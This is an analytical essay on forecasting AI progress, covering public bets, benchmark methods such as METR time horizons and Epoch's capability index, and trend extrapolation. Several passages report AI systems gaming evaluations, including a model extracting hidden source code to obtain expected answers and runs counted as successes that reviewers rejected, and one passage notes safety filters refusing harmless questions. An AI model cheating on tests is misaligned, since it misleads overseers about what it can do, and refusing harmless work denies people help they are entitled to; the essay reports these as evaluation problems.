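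Retests like these exaggerate progress somewhat, because GPT-3 would probably have got a few of the failed questions right on a second try. Luck is a poor explanation for 15 out of 15, but memorisation is a more plausible one, since the questions had been public for years. Alexander had checked each prompt against a similar one of his own, and a participant in the 2023 discussion rephrased a couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well.

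The suspicion was still reasonable. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) reported that GPT-3 now gave the same sensible reply every time to a silly question about Donald Trump's tweets, which it had earlier answered with varied nonsense about krill prices and North Korean phones. A clearer example appears in *Do the New AI Tools Actually Reason* (2024). Perez-Cruz and Shin gave GPT-4 a well-known logic puzzle about dates three times, and each time it solved the puzzle and explained the solution correctly, in a different style. When they changed the name and the months in the puzzle, GPT-4 still referred to "May" and "June" and made errors of logic. Anyone who had scored only the original puzzle would have overrated the model, as a few minutes of testing by hand showed.

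Marcus also argued in his defence that he cared about kinds of failure, not particular prompts. According to the archive entry *GPT-4*, he offered in 2022 to bet that within a day of getting access to that model, he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Users quickly found new errors when GPT-4 came out. For instance, it misidentified the third word of a sentence, though that is an error in counting words, not in physical reasoning. A forecast that the next model will still make some silly mistakes is very likely to come true, but it is of little use to a bookkeeper who wants to know about one kind of mistake.

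Alexander conceded that the corrected answers didn't refute Marcus's deeper view, since a programmer could fix every complaint about ELIZA, a primitive early chatbot, without making it intelligent. But the original failures didn't establish that view either. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* concludes that GPT had left open whether statistical AI could do everything a brain does.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published similar failures by GPT-3 in *The Economist* in June 2022. He and a colleague had asked the model when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and what fried eggs eat for breakfast. It answered such questions as if they made sense, and gave the world record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter saw a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath the model's flashy surface.

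Other users soon found that GPT-3 would reject many nonsense questions if the prompt mentioned that some might be nonsense, although Davis's test showed that it did this unreliably. One commenter in the discussion *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* argued that this only partly answered Hofstadter, because the warning made the task much easier. The commenter guessed that about one question in 10,000 is nonsense in ordinary text, whereas after such a warning a reader might expect one in three. To become 80% sure that a question is nonsense, a reader without the warning needs evidence about 40,000 times more likely to appear in a nonsense question than in a sensible one. With the warning, the evidence need be only eight times more likely.

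The argument soon mattered less because ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, handled Hofstadter's examples without any warning in the prompt. (Another commenter noted that the Channel question had a real answer, since an asylum seeker had once walked through the tunnel in about 11 hours.) By July 2023 Hofstadter was saying publicly that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI would soon eclipse human beings. His observation about GPT-3 had been correct, but a forecast for the next few years based on it would have been wrong within six months.

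### Two bets with written terms

In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan tested ChatGPT on his latest midterm exam in labour economics. It scored 31 out of 100, a D, according to Matthew Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Caplan then bet Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that by 30 January 2029 no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms. The AI would have one attempt at each exam, and Caplan would mark its answers as he marked his students'. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan wrote that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver, and that he saw no good reason to treat AI as an exception.

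In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 73 on the same exam, an A and what would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years, and roughly even odds of an A by 2029. He didn't concede the bet, but he put his chance of winning at 10% to 15%. He at first suspected that the exam was in GPT-4's training data, but the next month *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reported that GPT-4 had got the top score on an exam for a course he had never taught before. *On overexcitable children*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, records Caplan's verdict that "GPT-4 is the wolf" after decades of enthusiasts crying wolf.

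Caplan's D was an accurate mark for the model he tested, but he misjudged how fast models would improve. He couldn't measure that with a single test, so he borrowed an estimate from the history of technology in general. He learned more about language models from a second test three months later than from the 95% figure. The second result is also more convincing because Caplan, who marked the test, stood to lose money.

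Even so, an A from Caplan was narrow evidence. GPT-4 got only 3 points out of 10 on a simple supply-and-demand question about licensing car mechanics. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* describes an exam by another economist, at the University of Rochester, on which ChatGPT scored zero out of 90 and GPT-4 scored 4. He thought this should reassure students who worried about the value of their hard-won skills. GPT-4 scored 73% on Caplan's exam and about 4% on this one, and the two economists drew nearly opposite conclusions about it.

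Alexander's own bet was about image generation. In June 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 usually drew the right objects but combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. A commenter called Vitor thought truly solving this would take something close to general intelligence, while Alexander expected it to take a few months of further research. They bet $100 on five prompts, one of which asked for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert. Alexander would win if, on 1 June 2025, the best model could get every detail right in at least one of ten images for at least three of the prompts. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

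Three months later, Alexander (2022), in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, announced that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three prompts. Imagen would not generate people, so he had substituted robots, and he counted one robot as a farmer partly because it wore a hat. After readers objected, Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge had his professional evaluators judge the images. They accepted only one, because the llama had no clear bell on its tail and the red basketball was more orange than red. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, admits that he withdrew the claim to avoid embarrassing himself further, and reports how all five prompts eventually turned out.

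| Date | Model | Prompts correct | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

Gwern agreed in 2025 that Alexander had won. The December 2024 score still depended heavily on the judge, since the forum post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave the same model 4 out of 5.

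Alexander's mistake was roughly the opposite of Caplan's. He forecast progress correctly but misread the evidence in front of him, perhaps because he wanted it to prove him right. Other people were too optimistic as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 85 forecasters answering the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) collectively gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023, but no model did.

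As Vitor later remarked, the terms were generous to Alexander because they counted the best of ten images. If a model draws a scene correctly only 10% of the time, the chance of at least one correct image in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Such a model would have about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. Alexander reports that GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, which is far better than the bet required.

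In July 2025 Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won but rejected his essay's implication that GPT-4o had mastered composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so a company could have trained for them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had seen a similar failure with a complicated prompt of his own. The two men agreed on most of the facts but differed over how much five successes prove about image generation in general. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, about a year from now.

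### Disappointment in 2025, enthusiasm the following winter

Some users have correctly noticed less progress than benchmark scores suggested. In March 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong reported that new models had done little for a start-up's security product, even though their scores kept rising. A company that needs the same job done each time a model comes out is well placed to notice this. Its experience is sound evidence that higher scores weren't carrying over to its own product, and a warning to anyone who planned to buy a model based on its scores. It is much weaker evidence that progress had stopped elsewhere, or that the next few models wouldn't help the same product.

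Goedecke explains how scores can rise without users benefiting. Real problems come with far more context than a test can include, and he doubts that big companies would release a model without some set of tests on which it beats its competitors. If he is right, good scores at launch are little evidence that a model is more useful, because any new model from a big company would have them.

Users' disappointment with GPT-5 in August 2025 was misleading. Marcus counted the model as evidence that AI had hit a wall. According to Goedecke, he had said the same of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Within three months of GPT-5's poor reception, Goedecke was crediting it and its programming version with breaking Anthropic's monopoly on coding agents. People who tried GPT-5 in a chat window may well have been right that it felt little better there, but they would have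 needed to give it long programming jobs to see where it had improved.

Measures of the trend didn't show a stall either. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that newer models, including GPT-5.2, had continued the fast growth in time horizon that began in 2024. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* says that in 2025 opinion swung sharply while the models got a bit more useful every month.

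Opinion swung back during the winter, mainly because of coding agents. In October 2025 Karpathy had said that agents "just don't work" as replacements for employees, and that fixing their faults would take about a decade. Willison agreed that agents able to replace a person wouldn't arrive that year, but said that very good coding agents already had. They could both be right, because Karpathy was talking about a general employee and Willison about a program that writes code and runs it to see whether it works. That December, Willison used GPT-5.2 to translate a software library from one programming language to another in a few hours, while he bought a Christmas tree and watched a film. By early February, nine months after its release, Claude Code's annualized revenue was over $2.5 billion.

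The enthusiasm also affected formal forecasts. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had assumed that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years at an 80% success rate. He cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a simple trend calculation, dividing the threshold by three removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings, which is a little over six months at his estimated doubling time of four months. His median date for the milestone moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so his impression of one model may account for roughly a third of the change. Most of the other revisions were based on new measurements.

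Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from its author's earlier estimate of about 15%. Its strongest claims were limited to software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results take little effort to check. The author expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have an even chance of success on such tasks, even those that would take a person years or decades. A winter of successful programming provides little evidence for a much broader forecast that leaves out this restriction.

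### A change of forecast without a change of experience

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for his show. He had models tidy up transcripts, choose clips to post and help him write essays, and rated their work five out of ten. He was more troubled that they didn't improve with practice. A human editor learns an employer's taste over months, but a model that had begun to understand his preferences midway through a session lost that understanding when the session ended. He concluded that this inability to learn on the job was a basic obstacle that would take years to overcome.

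On that basis, he gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing people for missing receipts, and even odds that it could learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was still "moderately bearish in the short term".

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to the June essay that some extra training on Patel's own examples would probably have solved his podcasting problems, but that no company offered this in an easy form. If so, Patel had learned more about what the products of 2025 would do for a small business than about what the models could have done. His estimate of when AI would learn on the job also assumed that research would continue at a normal pace. Someone who worked on the scenario *AI 2027* questioned this assumption in another reply. If AI first became very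 good at programming, it might speed up AI research, and an advance that looked seven years away could arrive within months.

By November 2026 Patel had come to accept a similar argument. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) forecast that by 2030 AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier in the year he would have said this was at least most of a decade away. He cited METR's assessment of Anthropic and companies' figures on their own use of AI, but gave particular weight to mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 one could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

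Patel's own experience of using AI had changed much less. A reader called Jim, who used AI tools all day at work, said he wasn't seeing anything like this and asked whether Patel had a real job where he did the same. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered that he used the tools every day and that they were still worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, but "it can't be my video editor".

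Patel kept his observation and dropped the forecast he had based on it. He now thinks that a computer can check many results in AI research, as it can in mathematics, so models that are poor at most jobs could still become excellent at building better models. Patel's trouble with his video editing is weak evidence against this, and so is Jim's experience, because Jim's job probably isn't AI research. Another reader, Cindy Wu, raised a better objection. She argued that much of the difficulty in AI research lies in deciding what to measure, and that a computer can't check an answer until someone has decided that.

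None of Patel's dates has arrived, so his change of mind doesn't show that the 2025 forecasts were wrong or that the new one is right. Many other people also moved their forecasts to earlier dates that month. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought they were moving in the right direction but should have done so months before, when the companies first described their own pace. He also worried that some were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as expected when it was only a realistic possibility.

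## What benchmark scores measure and what they miss

To turn the bookkeeper's March reconciliation into a benchmark item, a designer has to decide in advance most of what the bookkeeper works out as she goes. The designer gives every model the same statement, ledger and instructions, and writes down what counts as a correct answer so that a program or another language model can grade the responses. If two accountants could reasonably post the same payment to different accounts, the designer has to reword the question, accept both answers or drop the item.

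Building a sound benchmark is hard even when the tasks are trivial. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues built a benchmark from questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They had 251 groups of questions after a trial with human volunteers, then discarded 115, mostly because of ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong reference answers, or variants that had changed the task. A language model marked the answers, and a later check suggested that about 3% of those it marked wrong were defensible.

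Benchmarks also leave out much of an ordinary job because they need precise questions and automatic marking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves dealing with other people and often produces results that no algorithm can score. When a bookkeeper can't identify a payment, she phones the owner. A benchmark designer usually has to put the answer somewhere in the files or leave the payment out, and the test then measures something narrower than bookkeeping. Even a perfectly marked test can have poor construct validity, meaning that it is a poor measure of the ability it is said to measure.

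### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express what models can do in human terms. It pays skilled people to attempt its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

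chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%. If β were 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes, so it would fail about one in five tasks of that length. A 99% horizon would be more useful to a bookkeeper, but METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

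The time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate can average over tasks that an agent always completes and tasks it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. One person could therefore have found it entirely dependable for a two-hour job, while another found it useless for a different one.

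The "human" in the definition is also new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the code would probably finish sooner, so METR thinks its times overestimate how long experienced staff would take.

Estimates of how long people take are particularly uncertain for long tasks. METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, including 31 that take eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR's averages ignore people who tried and failed. If the slowest people give up, the average covers only the faster ones, and a hard task looks shorter than it is. Accounting for these failures raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

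### How Epoch AI puts models and benchmarks on one scale

Models released years apart have often taken different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes them comparable by combining results from 41 benchmarks, using a method that educational testers developed for students who sit different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach. Its central formula gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

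expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results together, relying on models tested on several of the same benchmarks. If those models score lower on one benchmark than on another, the harder one gets a higher D, and a good score on it counts for more.

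Epoch AI's example compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Someone who follows only one benchmark would see the same improvement as a gain of either 20 or 47 points.

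The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI chose it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. A single number also hides differences between fields. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own area.

### The objection that AI ability has no scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not by how much. A score has to stand for what the test measures, and that in turn has to stand for what people care about. Each step can distort the gaps between models without changing their order. Lewis compares this to football, where running faster makes someone a better player, all else being equal, but running 10% faster doesn't make them 10% better.

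The distances between models on the ECI depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched for each benchmark. Other curves can fit the data equally well. Lewis concedes that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same, and worries more about how people choose benchmarks. Designers want tests that separate current models from one another. If AI progress were slowing, but each new test covered a narrower range of ability, models might still appear to climb steadily through the tests. The ECI formula can separate the effect of slower progress from that of narrower tests only if the assumption about the curves is right.

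Time horizons are measured in a real unit, but an extra hour does not represent a fixed amount of capability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Lewis points out that if every hour were an equal step, that one release would have been a bigger advance than everything before it. Treating equal multiples as equal steps is more plausible, but also inexact. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

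How much the choice of scale matters depends on the forecast. The question of when a model will succeed at half of METR's 40-hour tasks has an answer whether or not hours measure capability. But people who choose different scales can reach opposite conclusions from the same results about whether AI is improving faster than it did last year, so that question may have no answer until someone chooses a scale.

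### Why scores can be too high

AI companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at many tasks. This works best when a computer can check the result. Benchmark designers also favour tasks of this kind, so scores can rise quickly while models improve more slowly at work that is harder to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of these asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has found similar growth in time horizons outside software, but at different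 levels, and it expects horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Knowing that a model has a one-week horizon in programming therefore helps very little in predicting how long a bookkeeping job it could do.

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training text. Kelly and colleagues found signs of such memorisation in models' mistakes. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model had given the solution to the well-known version of a puzzle despite a changed detail, or had accepted a false premise. The memorised solution would have earned full marks on a benchmark that used the original puzzle. To limit contamination, they published only 112 of their 544 questions. OpenAI instead built ExploitBench, an internal test of hacking ability described in noze.it's *GPT-6 Astra*, from recent material that was unlikely to be in models'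 training text.

Models can also pass a test without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer in a hidden file. *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on METR's tasks of more than eight hours.

Even when a model passes a benchmark's tests honestly, its work may fall short of what an employer would accept. SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, gives a model a real bug from an open-source project and runs automatic tests on its fix. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, rejected half of the fixes that had passed, citing poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions. At that rate, a model that passed the tests 80% of the time would produce an acceptable fix only 40% of the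 time. METR also found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Maintainers might accept some of the rejected fixes after a round of corrections, as often happens with code that people write, but the benchmark score doesn't include the time somebody would spend making them.

A single-try score can also hide inconsistency, which Kelly and colleagues set out to measure. They arranged their 544 questions in 136 families, each with four versions of one question that differ in names, layouts or details. They ran every version six times and calculated how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The table gives results for four of the 18 models.

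| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but more than 29 points behind when all 16 tries had to be correct. Some of this wider gap comes from compounding. If a model's errors were independent, a single-try score of 97.8% would give 16 correct answers in a row 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra did better than that because it mostly failed the same few questions every time. On average across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

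Consistent failures are easier for the bookkeeper to manage, because she can learn which jobs to keep for herself. She should be especially careful with scanned receipts. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and reading text in images, which people found easy, was among the models' weakest areas.

These results probably overstate how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. The results also don't show that models are less consistent than people. People working without calculators got 90.8% of the original questions right, but they had only one try at each question, while the models had 16.

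### Why scores can be too low

A model may run out of its token budget before it finishes a task it can do. Kelly and colleagues tested models at different settings for reasoning effort, which affect how much a model writes to itself before answering. On the 16-try measure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% at its highest setting and 35.3% at its lowest. It could solve nearly every family of questions at least once at either setting, so the lower setting mainly made it less reliable. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its output limit before answering on only 2% of its tries, but this affected almost 15% of the families.

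A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. An agent may fail a bookkeeping test, for example, because a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, stops it from downloading a bank statement. In *Humanity's First Exam*, safety filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers to harmless questions. Counting those answers as correct would have raised its 16-try score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures because a model shouldn't refuse such questions. That is reasonable for someone choosing a model to use today, but a forecaster should be more cautious about counting them this way, because a company can loosen a filter without making the model any more capable.

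Weak elicitation can lower a model's score by far more than a few points, as it did when researchers first tested GPT-3. METR tries to prevent this by first running each model it tests on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses the software around the model and fixes failures unrelated to ability. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't test every model. In the spring of 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. The highest point on METR's chart might therefore have understated what the best AI could do.

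### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models do so well that its scores no longer distinguish between them. Under the ECI formula, an improvement from 140 to 150 on the index raises the expected ARC-AGI score by 47 points, but an improvement from 165 to 175 raises it only from 98.4% to 99.8%, a difference that a few badly worded questions could wipe out. A designer can spread the questions over a wider range of difficulty, but *A benchmark is a sensor* notes that this leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

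Saturation widens the error margins on time horizons. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If horizons double every 129 days, the rate *METR Benchmarking* gives for recent models, the Mythos interval spans about 11 months of progress. The estimate was good evidence that the model could do tasks that take a person a working day, but it gave little indication of whether the model could do week-long tasks.

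The remedy is to add harder tasks. METR's January expansion cut the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The November update included tasks that would take people much longer than any in the earlier set. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But timing longer tasks is expensive when several experts must each be paid to spend a month on the same one, so METR is likely to depend even more on estimates of how long people would take.

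### When a bias cancels out and when it doesn't

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of these criticisms and still use the scores to measure progress, by the same reasoning that the AI Futures Project applied to surveys of Anthropic's staff:

measured growth = true growth × (bias now ÷ bias then)

If the bias is constant, the last term is 1 and the measured growth is correct. ErnestScribbler's analysis supports this defence. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change every model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

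Outsiders can also check a fixed procedure. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so ErnestScribbler and Fithian could redo the work. In March 2026 METR corrected its own statistical mistake, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. Someone who just felt that Opus 4.6 was a great improvement could not have found and corrected an error that way.

The defence fails when the bias changes. Suppose models' true ability doubles over a year, while companies train more heavily on tasks like those in the test, so that scores overstate ability by 80% instead of 20%. Scores then triple, and readers can't tell from the scores alone how much of the increase is real.

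In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those runs gave 71 hours. The lowest and highest figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about 19 months of progress at 129 days per doubling. The rule for scoring cheating had made little difference when models seldom cheated, but it was now the largest influence on the result. METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

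The human times could also be biased. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than the times METR assigned them. This would understate the horizons of newer models most, because those horizons depend on the long tasks, so true progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

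Other evidence suggests an error in the opposite direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from models' ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google about AI's work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A fixed gap would mislead people about the level of AI capability but not about its growth. Naam argues, though, that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. The comparison is rough, since the horizons were converted from another index and the companies' work differs from METR's tasks.

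Comparing two measures doesn't always expose a changing bias. The ECI and METR's time horizons both showed faster progress from 2024, but Lewis warns that a shared flaw could explain the agreement. If companies began training harder on checkable tasks that year, scores on both would have risen faster even if progress on other kinds of work had not sped up.

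## Turning a benchmark trend into a forecast

Benchmark scores describe models that already exist. To predict when models will reach a given threshold, a forecaster has to extend the trend past the last data point, which means choosing a measure, a period of past data, a curve to fit to that data, and the threshold itself. The date then follows from the same arithmetic used earlier for uplift. If time horizons double at a steady pace, the time remaining is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(threshold ÷ present horizon), the number of doublings still to come.

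### A worked example

According to Faisal, METR's November 2026 figures put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, or a working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. The table uses the formula to project how long after that model's release the horizon would reach two higher thresholds. The last column uses the slower doubling time of seven months from METR's first paper.

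| Threshold | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |

At the faster pace, choosing a year-long task as the threshold instead of a month-long one adds 13 months. The choice of doubling time changes the forecast by about as much, and no trend determines which threshold a forecaster should use. An error in the starting level matters less. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon were 20 hours, the wait for any threshold would grow by one doubling time, whereas the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the distance to the threshold.

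The bookkeeper's month-end close shows how much the other choices matter. Suppose it takes her 20 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is already twice that, so the formula gives a date 3.6 months in the past, even though AI agents do poorly on accounting benchmarks.

One reason is that the 40-hour figure is for a 50% success rate. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14 hours at 50% but only one hour at 80%. METR's corrected figure at 50% is 12 hours. If Todd's ratio of 14 to 1 still holds, a forecaster who wants 80% reliability must add 3.8 doublings, or 14 months.

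Another reason is that METR's tasks mostly involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, all doubling every two to six months. But computers can check answers in all these fields. The best available figure for messier work is probably from Naam's comparison, in which horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company. Closing that gap takes five doublings, or 18 months.

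Together, the two corrections move the forecast date for the month-end close from the past to a little over two years from now. This estimate is very rough, because one correction comes from an older model and the other from a company whose work is nothing like bookkeeping. It also assumes that the gap Naam found is constant, although Naam argues that it is growing. But the corrections add 32 months in total, and a forecaster who looked only at METR's chart would have left out both.

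### How estimates of the doubling time have changed

METR's first paper, in March 2025, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It added that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but the forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported this faster estimate. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

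METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks. The fitted trend depended heavily on the first year included.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to go from 40 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 36 months |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 7-fold | 24 months |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold | 16 months |

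Choosing the first row rather than the last makes the forecast date for year-long tasks 20 months later, although the measurements are the same.

Part of the apparent speedup came from the change of tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR says the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and that it followed no rigid rule in choosing tasks.

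The change of tasks can't fully explain the shorter doubling time. Even on the old tasks, the doubling time was 109 days for models since 2024, far below the long-run figure. Partly for this reason, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project cut their estimates of the doubling time in early 2026 from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. In a steady extrapolation, the cut to 4 months shortens the time to every forecast milestone by 27%.

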